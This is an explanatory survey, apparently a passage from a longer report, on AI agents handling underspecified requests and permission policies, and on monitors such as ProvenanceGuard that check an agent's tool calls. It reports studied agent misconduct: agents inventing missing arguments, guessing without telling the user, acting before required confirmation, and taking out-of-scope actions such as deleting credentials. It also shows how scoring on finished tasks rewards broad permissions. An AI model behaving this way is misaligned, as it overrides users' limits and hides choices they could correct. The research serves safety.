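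Training models to follow instructions may make them worse at noticing when a request is incomplete. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) compared translations of ambiguous and unambiguous sentences. The translations of ambiguous sentences varied more, but the difference was smaller in models with this training, which most products use, than in models without it.

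*CLAIM* compares the outputs of several models, which helps when the models tend to respond differently. It would still miss the gap in the request if they all chose all-inactive. Outputs can also differ when the request is clear. *Identifying & Interactively Refining Ambiguous User Goals for Data Visualization Code Generation* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity in the request from a model's own uncertainty, which can be measured by the number of different programs it writes. A model too weak to interpret "merged" could produce several policies for a clear instruction and trigger an unnecessary question.

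### Checking required fields

SAGE-Agent, from the previous section, used tool schemas to find unknown arguments. A simpler method matches the request to an operation, lists the fields that operation requires, and asks about any empty ones. In a case from *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026), a user said "fill up my car" without giving an amount, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, correctly asked how many litres. In another case, the user wanted the car refuelled and the engine started, but the refuelling tool was missing. The same model started the engine and never mentioned the fuel. Checking required fields can only detect the kinds of gap that the designers included a field for.

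The check also has to happen before a model fills in the fields, because a made-up value hides the fact that a field was empty. In Noisy-ToolBench, an earlier benchmark that *AgentAbstain* describes, agents tended to make up missing arguments.

The payments request fills in both the operation, `delete_branch`, and the resource, `payments`. If the software looks up the name and finds two matching repositories, it detects that the target is ambiguous. It doesn't detect that the request leaves open whose branches the agent may delete, because most conditions in a permission policy are optional. While a refuelling call cannot run without an amount, a policy without a creator condition is valid and lets the agent delete everyone's branches.

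Designers could require a value for every condition, so that "any creator" had to be an explicit choice. The system would then ask about creator, age, merge status and expiry for almost every request. If a model filled in the answers to spare the user these questions, the system would again be resolving missing details silently.

### Requiring evidence for every choice

She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, start from an action the agent proposes and look for whatever in the context justifies it. Their program, ProvenanceGuard, checks each tool call that would change something, such as a payment or an email, and lets calls that only read information pass. It blocks a call that fails any of three conditions:

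```
ToolProven    =  ∃ d ∈ D, s :  SpecifiedBy(t, d) ∧ ContributeTo(s, q)
                               ∧ RelevantTo(d, s)

ParamProven   =  CanAddress(d, a, s)
                 ∧ ∀ (p, v) ∈ a  ∃ e ∈ E(q, h) :  DerivedFrom(p, v, e)

InterpProven  =  ¬∃ (t′, a′) different from (t, a) :  Admissible(t′, a′, s)
```

Here *t* is the proposed tool, *a* its parameter values, *q* the user's request, *D* the tool documentation and *h* the record of earlier calls and their results. A subtask *s* is a step small enough for one tool call.

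The tool condition requires documentation showing that the tool suits a subtask that advances the request. If the user says "request $30 from Daniel" and the agent calls a tool that sends money, the condition fails. The parameter condition requires every value to suit the subtask and to follow from evidence in the request or the record. In the same example, an amount of $300 would fail. The evidence need not contain the exact value, so two months of rent at $850 a month supports a payment of $1,700. Text that the agent is meant to compose, such as the body of an email, is exempt.

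The interpretation condition deals with underspecification. A call is admissible if it meets the first two conditions, and the proposed call passes only if it is the only admissible call for its subtask. For example, if a user tells the agent to "handle" a payment request, paying it fails this condition because declining it is equally well supported. A language model makes most of these judgements in separate steps. The prompt for the last step omits the agent's proposed action so that the model does not simply rationalise it.

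She and colleagues tested the program on recorded agent runs. They took cases from the benchmark Agent-SafetyBench in which agents call tools without the necessary information, generated new runs with GPT-5 and labelled the runs by hand. The agent took an action the request did not justify in 148 runs and took no such action in 34. WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks, supplied 62 runs that departed from the expected actions and 326 that wholly or partly succeeded. Eleven models each judged every run five times with each of three methods.

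| Average across 11 models | Model asked directly | All checks in one prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned runs missed, WorkBench | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Aligned runs stopped, Agent-SafetyBench | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs stopped, WorkBench | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

With ProvenanceGuard, all eleven models missed fewer than 5% of the misaligned runs on Agent-SafetyBench. On WorkBench, they missed between 0.3% (Gemini 3 Flash) and 51.0% (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite). Two strong models did better on WorkBench when asked directly, without ProvenanceGuard. GPT-5 missed 2.3% instead of 7.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 13.1% instead of 19.5%.

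She and colleagues do not break the results down by type of error. The Agent-SafetyBench runs come mostly from underspecified requests, so the fall from 44.3% to 2.1% is the closest available figure for underspecification alone. But it does not isolate the effect of the interpretation check. If the parameter check stops a run because the agent invented an email address, the run counts as caught, whether or not the interpretation check would have detected a second reading of the request. The 14.5% rate of needless stops is also uncertain because it represents only about five of 34 runs.

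ProvenanceGuard could miss that the payments request doesn't say whose branches to delete. Suppose the agent's plan says "delete the merged branch `invoice-fix`", which a colleague created. The deletion tool suits that step, the branch name appears in the list the agent retrieved, and no other call would carry out the step. All three conditions hold because the agent already decided whose branches to delete when it wrote the plan. The ProvenanceGuard paper acknowledges that the program checks an action against the agent's own plan, which may already depart from the request.

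A compile step has no proposed action to check, but it could require evidence for each condition in a draft policy and then look for other policies with equal support. Looking for other policies matters more for over-grants. The all-inactive policy is risky because it lacks a creator condition, and checking the evidence for the conditions it does have would not reveal the missing one. Here too, finding the narrower policy depends on a model thinking of it.

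### Trading missed gaps for needless questions

In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error on matched pairs of tasks. They took data-science competitions, in which an agent builds a model to make predictions from a dataset, and created an ambiguous version of each.

In 51 tasks, the researchers hid which column the agent should predict. One original task asks for the number of bicycle rentals, in a column called `count`. The ambiguous version asks only for a "value", renames the column `val_1` and adds a decoy, `val_2`, with the same values in a different order. They tuned the decoys to be about as predictable as the real columns. Six methods of guessing the right column, some using strong language models, were correct 49–63% of the time, which was not reliably better than chance.

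Another 61 tasks kept the original data but omitted the scoring rule, so the agent couldn't tell, for example, whether to submit probabilities or yes/no answers. Language models and human reviewers checked that each ambiguous version had at least two plausible readings and that the choice between them mattered.

Before starting work, an agent could look at the data and ask one question. The permissive prompt told it that it could ask or write "NONE". The conservative prompt added that it should ask only if the instructions and data could not answer its question, and that unnecessary questions carried a penalty. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of ambiguous tasks on which the agent asked a question, and the second is the percentage of complete tasks on which it did. A perfect detector would score 100 / 0.

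| Agent's model | Hidden column, permissive | Hidden column, conservative | Hidden scoring rule, permissive | Hidden scoring rule, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 / 51 | 94 / 0 | 100 / 33 | 70 / 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 / 88 | 96 / 2 | 95 / 95 | 16 / 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 / 100 | 67 / 2 | 100 / 100 | 5 / 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94 / 65 | 33 / 4 | 100 / 87 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100 / 98 | 51 / 8 | 79 / 87 | 0 / 5 |

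With the conservative prompt, both Gemini models came close to a perfect score on hidden columns. In other cases, the prompt mostly reduced one type of error but increased the other. When the scoring rule was missing, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from asking about every task to asking about almost none. Stoisser and colleagues recommend that developers use training or prompt design to improve models' judgement about when to ask.

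Which prompt is better depends on how common the gaps are. Suppose one request in five has a gap like the hidden column. Over 100 requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 would ask 100 questions with the permissive prompt and miss nothing. With the conservative prompt, it would ask 15 and miss six or seven gaps. If every question about a gap resolves it, the permissive prompt is better only when missing a gap is more than about 13 times as bad as asking a question. In the overnight payments example, the answer was worth 25 and the question cost 10, a ratio of 2.5, so the conservative prompt would be better even there.

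A high rate of asking doesn't show that a model noticed missing information, because models can also ask when nothing is missing. On complete hidden-column tasks with the permissive prompt, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's questions were about style. On complete scoring-rule tasks, Gemini 3 Flash made requests outside the scope of the exercise, such as modelling advice, in 85% of runs.

Agents also did the reverse, noticing a gap but not mentioning it to the user. When Stoisser and colleagues did not invite questions, agents predicted the wrong column in 39–63% of runs. Gemini 3 Flash explicitly identified the missing column in its reasoning or code in 64% of its runs, but none of its final answers presented the choice as an assumption the user could correct. When the scoring rule was missing, agents did not mention it in their working records in at least 91% of runs.

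The two sets of tasks come from different benchmarks, and Stoisser and colleagues warn against comparing the size of their effects. Still, an agent that opens the data can see two candidate columns, while nothing in the files shows that a scoring rule is missing. Similarly, with permissions, a search can turn up two repositories with similar names, but it won't reveal that nobody has limited whose branches the agent may delete.

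### Asking, assuming or showing no awareness

Deep research agents search the web in many steps and write long reports with citations. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied how these agents respond when a query leaves out important details. To find out what people omit, the team collected queries over two weeks from three junior researchers, who revised each unsuccessful query until the report satisfied them. In 176 pairs of first and final queries, the final query added information. The first query lacked scope, such as a period or population, in 45% of these pairs, a precise technical term in 37% and a preference about the answer in 33%.

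A language model then removed the same kinds of information from queries in three benchmarks, and two of the researchers checked the results. The agents received no hint that queries might be incomplete. Wen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to classify each response as "Ask" if the agent asked the user for clarification instead of answering, "Assume" if it acknowledged the gap and answered under a stated assumption, or "Unaware" if it showed no sign of noticing the gap. The model's labels closely matched human labels on about 192 responses. The ranges below cover the three benchmarks.

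| Agent | Information removed | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | scope | 0% | 7–42% | 58–93% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | scope | 0–2% | 5–43% | 57–93% |
| Tongyi-DR | scope | 0% | 3–15% | 85–97% |
| DR Tulu-8B | all applicable kinds | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | all applicable kinds | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi-DR | all applicable kinds | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

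The reports often answered a different question from the one the user had in mind. Wen and colleagues scored each report against the complete query. On one benchmark, DR Tulu-8B's average score fell from 0.79 to 0.62 when the scope was removed from the query, and to 0.29 when everything was removed. Its citations were about as accurate as before, so a reader checking the sources would find little wrong.

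Not every omission lowered the report's score. One query concerned a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the surgery was left out, the report discussed patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Another query lost "moderate-to-severe" before the name of a skin disease, and the report still got full marks. Some "Unaware" responses were therefore harmless guesses. The study classified responses only to the shortened queries, so it doesn't measure how often models ask needless questions.

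In three of the four conditions, "Assume" runs, in which the agent stated an assumption, lost more quality than "Unaware" runs. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when the query is hard to interpret, in which case those runs would have gone worse anyway. Also, nobody could correct the assumption before the agent wrote the report. The result is therefore weak evidence about a compile step that shows the user "old means your own merged branches" and waits for approval.

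### Complete tasks with incomplete limits

In *Ambig-DS* and the deep research study, the missing information (a column, a scoring rule or a group of patients) would have helped the agent do what the user wanted. A permission policy also has to specify what the agent may do while completing the task. "Fix the failing test in payments" can be a complete task if only one test is failing, but it doesn't specify whether the agent may change the test itself, install a package or edit code that other teams use. A detector that looks for missing task information would have nothing to flag, so the agent could start immediately.

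A request can also leave the task open but make the permissions clear. A user might write, "Build something interesting in my practice repository. You can change anything in there, but nothing outside it." An agent might reasonably ask what to build, but the compile step doesn't need the answer because the user has already set the limit.

These tests mostly concern *N*, the actions the task needs, but an over-grant depends on *W*, the actions the user is willing to allow. A model that is certain about *N* can still be wrong about *W*. The tasks with a hidden scoring rule come closest to this case, because the agent can finish them without the missing information. With the conservative prompt, four of the five models asked about no more than 16% of these tasks. A direct test of limits would pair two requests for the same complete task, one that states the user's limit and one that omits it.

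## Tests with simulated users of which questions help

An agent that notices a gap in a request still has to ask about the right thing and word the question so that it gets a usable answer. To test this, researchers usually take a task, hide part of its goal from the agent, and let the agent question a simulated user, a language model that has read the full goal. They score the finished task and count the questions. The score means little unless it is compared with the agent's scores when it never asks and when it has the full goal from the start.

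ClarifyBench, the test used for SAGE-Agent, follows this design. More recent studies also use simulated users to train the model that asks the questions, through reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task several times, a program gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training makes the behaviour that earned higher rewards more common. The questions the model learns to ask therefore depend on what the program rewards.

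### Rewarding a question for its answer

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes a simulated user who asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" when the table has figures for 2018 and 2019. One model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. A model trained with the paper's method, CIGAsk, asked which period the user meant, was told 2019, and gave the right figure.

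CIGAsk tells such questions apart by measuring how much each reply helped. A reference model, which training leaves unchanged, gives the probability of the correct answer *y*\* twice, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once with the reply blanked out. The question earns the difference between the logarithms:

```
IG = log P_ref(y* | question, reply) − log P_ref(y* | question, no reply)
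```

As an invented example, suppose the reference model gives the correct figure a probability of 0.2 without a reply. If the reply "2019" raises that to 0.8, the gain is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The vague question leaves the probability at 0.2, so its gain is 0. A misleading reply that lowered the probability to 0.1 would have a gain of −0.69, which the program would raise to −0.5 because it limits gains to between −0.5 and 2.

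The information-gain formulas covered earlier estimate, before the agent asks, how much a reply would narrow the possibilities. CIGAsk measures the effect after the reply, using the correct answer for comparison, which is possible only in training.

This reward doesn't teach a model when to ask, because an attempt without a question has no reply to score. Li and colleagues therefore add a signed bonus, based on a label that marks each request as ambiguous or clear:

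```
r_asym = +ρ   ambiguous request, agent asks
         −ρ   ambiguous request, agent does not ask
         −ρ   clear request, agent asks
          0   clear request, agent does not ask

reward = F1 + α · IG + r_asym        with α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.3
```

F1 measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct answer. In the example, a correct answer after the question about the period scores 1 + 0.3 × 1.39 + 0.3, or about 1.72. A lucky guess scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Training credits the IG term to the question and the other two terms to the whole attempt.

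Taken alone, the bonus favors asking when the probability *p* that a request is ambiguous is above one third. Asking earns 0.3*p* − 0.3(1 − *p*) on average, and not asking earns −0.3*p*. The threshold is the same for harmless and dangerous requests. Changing ρ wouldn't move it, because ρ scales all the terms equally. To train a compile step this way, developers would have to set the penalty for not asking about an ambiguous request separately, and raise it for requests where a wrong policy would do more harm.

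The main test was PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. All rows below use Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Answer score (F1) | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt that lets the model choose | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Training on example conversations only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
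| CIGAsk without the signed bonus | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for replies | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

The model rarely asked questions without the bonus. When the reward for replies was removed, it still asked often, but its score on the requests it asked about dropped from 0.768 to 0.700. The choice of reference model mattered even more, as the overall score fell to 0.607 when the model in training scored its own questions.

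About 16% of the user requests in PACIFIC are ambiguous. At the rates in the last row, 1,000 requests would produce about 140 clarifying questions about ambiguous requests and 218 about clear ones. CIGAsk was far more selective with Google's Gemma-2-9B, asking clarifying questions for about 81% of ambiguous requests and 3% of clear ones. Every figure comes from a single training run, so some of the difference between the two models may be due to chance.

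### Whether the user can answer

A question about the right gap can still fail if the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this with bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems in which automated tests check the repair. OpenAI's GPT-5 rewrote 500 reports to leave out certain kinds of information, such as the error message or the software version. A separate model asked all its questions in one round, and GPT-5 answered them from the original report before a coding agent started work. This timing resembles a compile step, but the answers inform a repair instead of a policy.

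Across 700 rewritten reports, the missing information cut the agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. The researchers predicted success from the kinds of information present, then used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to estimate how much each kind contributed. Error information had the highest estimate, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the ranking is tentative. They also argue that the details people omit most often are not the most useful ones. The evidence for that is shaky, because the paper gives the share of reports lacking error information as 65% in one place and 33% in another.

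They then trained CLARITI, a questioner with 8 billion parameters, on a reward with four equal parts:

```
reward = ¼ (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance)
```

Non-redundancy is the share of questions whose answers are not already in the shortened report. Diversity is the share that are neither repetitive nor generic. Answerability is the share whose answers appear in the original report, so "Which Python version?" might count, but a question about hidden internal state would not. Relevance is an average of weights from the Shapley analysis, which range from 0.340 for a question about the error to 0.065 for one about outside references.

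A set of questions that fails one check gets no points for that check and is not tested on the later ones. The redundancy check comes first because a question whose answer is already in the report is easy to answer and would otherwise inflate the answerability score.

| Questioner, on 250 reports | Tasks solved | Questions | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
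| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| CLARITI trained without answerability | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
| CLARITI trained without relevance | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
| None, with the complete report | 41.6% | – | – |

CLARITI succeeded on only three more tasks than GPT-5, so the two are level on success. The main difference is that CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. Of CLARITI's questions, 26% were about the error itself, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. In one case where GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, CLARITI asked none.

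Success levelled off as the number of questions grew, while the share of answerable questions fell. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute this to useless exchanges, which fill the agent's context with irrelevant text and can distract it from the repair. They cite the version trained without answerability, which barely beat not asking at all. But GPT-5 nano had the same answerable share as that version, asked twice as many questions and solved more tasks, so answerability can't be the whole explanation. Agents may also ask more questions about harder reports. The results are stronger evidence for asking a few well-chosen questions than for the claim that an unanswerable question does harm by itself.

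*Ambig-SWE* (2026), an earlier paper with the same first author, reportedly found a gain of up to 74% from interaction. This figure is unconfirmed, and "up to" would describe only the best case. On tasks like these it could only be a relative gain, because a gain of 74 percentage points would put the agent far above its score with the complete report. CLARITI's improvement from 22.4% to 36.8% is 14.4 percentage points, or 64% in relative terms. A relative gain of 74% from the same starting score would bring the agent to 39%.

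CLARITI's definition of an answerable question works poorly for permissions. "May the agent change the test itself?" has no answer in most bug reports, so the reward would count it as unanswerable, although the user could answer it immediately. Of the six kinds of missing information in the study, only implementation details can concern what the agent may touch, since they can include which functions to modify. A questioner trained on this reward would learn to avoid many of the questions that a compile step needs.

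### Comparing a question with carrying on

Even a relevant, answerable question may be unnecessary. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking about an arrival deadline can settle the choice, while asking which airline the user prefers can't help with it, even though the answer reveals something about the user.

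They define the value of a question as the difference it makes to the agent that will use the answer:

```
g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)
```

Here *h* is the conversation so far and *z* is the thing to ask about. *Q* is the expected task score if the agent asks about *z*, and *V* is the expected score if it continues without asking about *z*, though it may ask something else later. Both scores already include any penalty the benchmark sets for asking a question.

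The value-of-information rule covered earlier assumes that the system makes the best use of every answer. Huang and colleagues instead measure what the agent being trained does with each answer, so an answer that the agent ignores has no value.

During training, the program copies a conversation at one point and finishes it several times with the same hidden goal. Typically, two copies carry on without asking anything, two ask the question that looks most promising and one asks a different question. If both copies that ask the promising question succeed and only one of the two that ask nothing does, the question's estimated value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A small separate model, the controller, learns to predict these values, and in use it asks whenever the highest prediction is above zero. The estimates have to be updated during training because the agent gets better at using answers. In one travel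 task, the user asked for "the same airline logo on every plane." The untrained agent copied the phrase into a search that failed, while the trained one found a suitable itinerary.

One test was IN3, a 2024 set of vague and complete instructions, with the missing details ranked by importance. The agent was Qwen3-4B, another small open model.

| Training | Correct decision on whether to ask | Missing details recovered, by importance |
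|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 54.3% |
| Example conversations | 77.5% | 63.2% |
| CLEAT | 84.0% | 67.6% |

CLEAT asked at least one question on 85.6% of the vague instructions but failed to recover about a third of the missing detail. A compile step that performed this way would often detect that it needed to ask and still write an incomplete policy. CLEAT also recovered more detail than training on examples did, but the difference was no larger than the variation between runs.

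An agent can sometimes handle a missing detail without asking. One IN3 instruction asked for a script to average the values in a data file, without naming the column. The untrained agent used the first column, and the trained one wrote a script that let the user pick. A script that works for any column covers every interpretation of the request and does no harm. A permission policy that covered every interpretation would have to allow everything that any of them requires, so it would grant more than the task needs.

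### Asking before the work or during it

CLARITI asks questions before the agent has done anything, whereas Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, tested questions asked during the task. They added a small model called a clarifier to τ-Bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. After every tool call, including successful ones, the clarifier decides whether to ask the customer anything. Their main example is a call that fails because a detail is missing.

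A question's reward is how much the average log-probability of the customer's complete goal rises when the question and its answer are added to the conversation. In one case, a customer wanted to swap a pair of trainers. Asking how she wanted to pay revealed a gift card number and raised the average from −3.26 to −2.62, a reward of about 0.65. Asking whether she still wanted the swap lowered the average slightly, giving a reward of −0.05.

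Across five agents, the clarifier raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% while asking 1.2 questions per task. With an untrained model more than four times its size, which asked 2.6 questions per task, the success rate was 23.0%. The airline half of the average is based on only 50 tasks, so a single task changes that half by two points. In a separate experiment with one agent, Deng and colleagues varied how many questions the clarifier could ask. Success peaked at a moderate number and then flattened or fell, much as it did with the bug reports.

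Another of their comparisons bears indirectly on timing. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the success rate was 15.4% without a clarifier, 17.8% with one, and 18.0% when the customer gave the complete goal in the first message. So information that arrived during the work raised the success rate about as much as information given at the start. But this agent failed more than 80% of the tasks even with the complete goal, so timing could have had little effect on the results. CLARITI's questions recovered three-quarters of the success lost to missing information, but that study used a different agent, task and simulated user, so comparing the two studies can't show when it is better to ask.

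A correct result also doesn't show whether the clarifying question came before the action. One airline customer wanted a cabin upgrade for "up to $600", which could have meant the upgrade alone or the whole trip. The agent looked up the booking and bought the upgrade before the clarifier asked what the limit covered. The price was within the limit, so the result looked correct, but the agent had broken the airline's rule that it must get the customer's confirmation first.

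A system that asks only after a failure will also never ask about a permission policy that is too broad, because such a policy causes no refusals. Checking after every call is safer if one of the checks comes between listing the branches and deleting them. In the airline case, the clarifier could have asked after the booking lookup but didn't. The enforcement layer could guarantee a pause by withholding all write permissions until the question is answered.

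To properly compare asking early with asking late, researchers would need to have the same agent ask the same question before its first action in one group of trials and after its first failure in another. They would also need to record every irreversible step the agent took before it received the answer.

### What simulated users leave out

In all four studies, the simulated user has a settled goal before the conversation starts, whereas a real user asked about colleagues' unmerged branches may not have thought about them until that moment. The simulated user also replies to every question and doesn't become impatient as the agent asks more. It may say that it doesn't remember a detail, but it never ignores the agent, changes its mind or clicks an option just to dismiss the question.

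Small changes to the simulated user can change what the questioner learns to ask. Deng and colleagues first trained with τ-Bench's usual customer, who answered any vague question by revealing the next part of the goal. The clarifier soon asked little except whether there was anything else to add. They had to write a stricter customer who gave such questions no useful answer. A clarifier in a compile step would probably come to rely on "Any other limits I should know about?" in the same way, but real people often can't list limits that nobody has suggested to them.

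The results also depend on how accurately the simulated user answers. Li and colleagues replaced their simulated user, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a model of only 3 billion parameters. In a check of eight conversations, its replies matched the hidden goal once. In one, it answered a question about the period with the 2019 fiscal year, but the goal was a change between two quarters. With this user, CIGAsk asked questions about 46% of ambiguous requests instead of 87%, and its score after asking fell from 0.768 to 0.536. A model with 7 billion parameters answered all eight correctly and gave nearly the same results as GPT-4o. The simulated user therefore doesn't need to be a large model, but a questioner trained with unreliable users may learn that asking rarely helps.

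The number of questions is a poor measure of the effort needed to answer them. On one bug report, GPT-5 nano asked for the build commands, their order and any custom scripts in a single question. On the same report, CLARITI first asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output. Each request counts as one question. A person would have to produce the screenshots, while a simulated user can answer from the text of the original report. Studies of people answering permission questions, covered later, give better evidence about effort and carelessness.

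The same model sometimes fills several roles. GPT-5 rewrote the bug reports, answered the questions and judged whether they were answerable, and it was also one of the questioners tested. In the CLEAT tests, one Qwen model simulated the users and did the model-based judging. A question that suits the model may score better than it would with a person. The trained questioners had at most 9 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues note that they haven't tested their method on much larger models.

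### Why finished tasks favour broad permissions

Even with perfect simulated users, scoring the finished task creates another problem. Suppose a test of the payments request checks only that every branch the user wanted gone is gone. With the invented probabilities used earlier, a system that silently compiles own-merged for an unattended job passes half the time. A question that settles which reading the user meant would raise that to 100%, so by CLEAT's measure the question is worth 0.5.

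Suppose the system compiles the all-inactive policy without asking, and the agent deletes everything that policy allows. The run passes under all three readings, so asking the question adds nothing to the score, and lowers it if questions are penalized. Training on this score would therefore teach the system to grant the broadest policy and stop asking.

A stricter test could also check that all the other branches survive, which would catch an agent that deleted a colleague's unfinished work. But a policy that allowed the deletion would still get full marks if the agent happened not to carry it out, even though an attacker could exploit the permission or the agent could later use it by mistake.

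A better test would score the policy itself before the agent acts. The following measure is a proposal and not one that these studies used. It takes *P*, the actions the policy allows, *W*, those the user is willing to allow, and *N*, those the task needs:

```
loss = o · |P outside W| + u · |N outside P| + c · (questions asked)
```

The bars mean the number of actions in the set, *o* is the loss for each action wrongly allowed, *u* is the loss for each action wrongly forbidden, and *c* is the loss for each question. If the user meant all-merged, the results would be as follows.

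| Policy | Wanted branches all deletable | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly forbidden | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| own-merged, chosen silently | no | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| all-merged, after a question | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| all-inactive, chosen silently | yes | 9 | 0 | 0 |

A score that rewards finishing tasks and asking few questions ranks the all-inactive policy first. If each wrongly allowed branch adds 10 to the loss, each wrongly forbidden branch adds 1, and the question adds 5, then the silent broad policy has a loss of 90, the silent narrow policy 20, and the policy reached by asking 5. These weights are invented, so a benchmark should publish the separate counts to let readers apply their own.

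The test's designers would have to write down *W* as well as *N*, which ordinary task benchmarks don't require. They would also need to try each policy on several versions of the repository, including one from the following month to expose a missing time limit. If more than one policy would satisfy the user, the designers could score against the closest acceptable one.

CIGAsk's reward could be adapted similarly, to measure how much a reply raises the probability of the intended policy rather than the probability of a financial figure. The reward would then favour questions about limits even when the agent could finish the task without asking them. It would still need the loss above, because the same rise in probability could come from a question that prevents nine harmful deletions or from one that prevents a brief refusal.

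## Experiments on agents whose limits were left unstated

An agent can finish a task without knowing its limits, so scoring only the finished work can miss cases where it oversteps them. Several benchmarks from 2026 therefore also record the agent's other actions. They leave the forbidden actions technically possible and compare the agent's behaviour with limits the researchers wrote down beforehand.

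None of these agents worked under a compiled policy. The experiments show how agents use broad permissions when the request doesn't specify limits.

### Taking a limit out of the request

The most direct test is to run the same task with and without a stated limit. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, did this with 76 tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each task had two prompts, identical except that one included text setting out what the user consented to. In one scenario, a user casually asks the agent to clean up a folder that holds two junk files, two project files and `.env.old`, the only copy of the credentials for a live system.

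Without that block, the share of runs with at least one out-of-scope action rose from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Qu and colleagues treat these increases as upper bounds because they selected the 76 tasks by hand. In their main set of 500 tasks, which also varied the wording, the files and the distractions, the increase for GLM-4.6 was 2.6 percentage points instead of 17.1. Results on the smaller set also varied with the random seed, with MiniMax-M2.7's share falling from 21.1% to 6.6% under a different one.

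In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version was complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Each of five models attempted every version three times in each of four agent programs, for 20,160 runs.

Unclear goals cut the share of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut it by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73.0 points, a drop that checking only the finished work would have missed.

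The 73-point fall shows that the agents seldom stayed within an unstated limit by chance when Huang and colleagues gave them a tool that broke it. It doesn't show that the agents ignored limits they could have worked out, because every run was judged against the original constraints, including those the agent had no way of learning.

The AM-Bench agents received no answers to their questions, so the researchers estimated what answers would have achieved. They replaced each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the complete version of the task. This assumes that the agent gets a perfect answer and uses it fully, yet most of the constraint violations remained. The method can improve only the runs in which the agent asked a question.

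### One instruction in 32 versions

UnderSpecBench, the benchmark by Ji and colleagues that supplied the earlier classification of gaps, varies three features together, whereas AM-Bench changes one kind of information at a time. Its 69 task families come from DevOps (building, releasing and running software) and include deleting stale branches, rolling back a release and silencing an alert. Ji and colleagues based each family on a documented incident, a known security flaw or a tool's documentation.

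| Feature | Levels | Access-control attribute | Clearest or safest wording | Least clear or riskiest wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of intent | 4 | action | states the operation in full | omits context and hints at a live system |
| Certainty of target | 4 | object | gives one object's full name | "the old one", which fits several objects |
| Potential damage | 2 | environment | a contained system | a shared or production system |

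The combinations give 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all. Ji and colleagues wrote the clearest version by hand and produced the other 31 by swapping phrases. The files, tools and correct action stay the same, so any change in behaviour comes from the wording.

The third column links each feature to an attribute in the NIST access-control model described earlier. The link is loosest for potential damage, because moving a task to a production system shows the agent that a mistake would do more harm but doesn't remove a fact from the request. None of the three features isolates open extent, although the scoring registers actions that go too far.

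The task family about stale branches illustrates how the scoring works. Ji and colleagues don't print its prompts, so the details here are invented. The user wants the agent to delete `tmp-export`, a merged branch of her own, and the prompt is "remove the old one". The task's answer file lists `tmp-export` as the intended object and all other branches as protected. After the run, a program compares the repository with its earlier state, checks the command log and scores the run on three yes/no questions.

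| What the agent does | Intended action done | Wrong target | Too broad | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deletes `tmp-export` | yes | no | no | safe success |
| deletes another of her merged branches instead | no | yes | no | overstep |
| deletes `tmp-export` with a force option it didn't need | yes | no | yes | overstep |
| deletes every merged branch, including colleagues' | yes | yes | yes | overstep |
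| asks which branch she means and stops | no | no | no | no action |

An ordinary test of task completion would pass the first, third and fourth of these runs. A language model labels only the runs that contain no action, sorting them into questions, refusals and other endings. Its labels matched a human annotator's in 85 of 100 cases, and the annotator marked seven of the other 15 as unclear.

### Agents guessed at unclear targets

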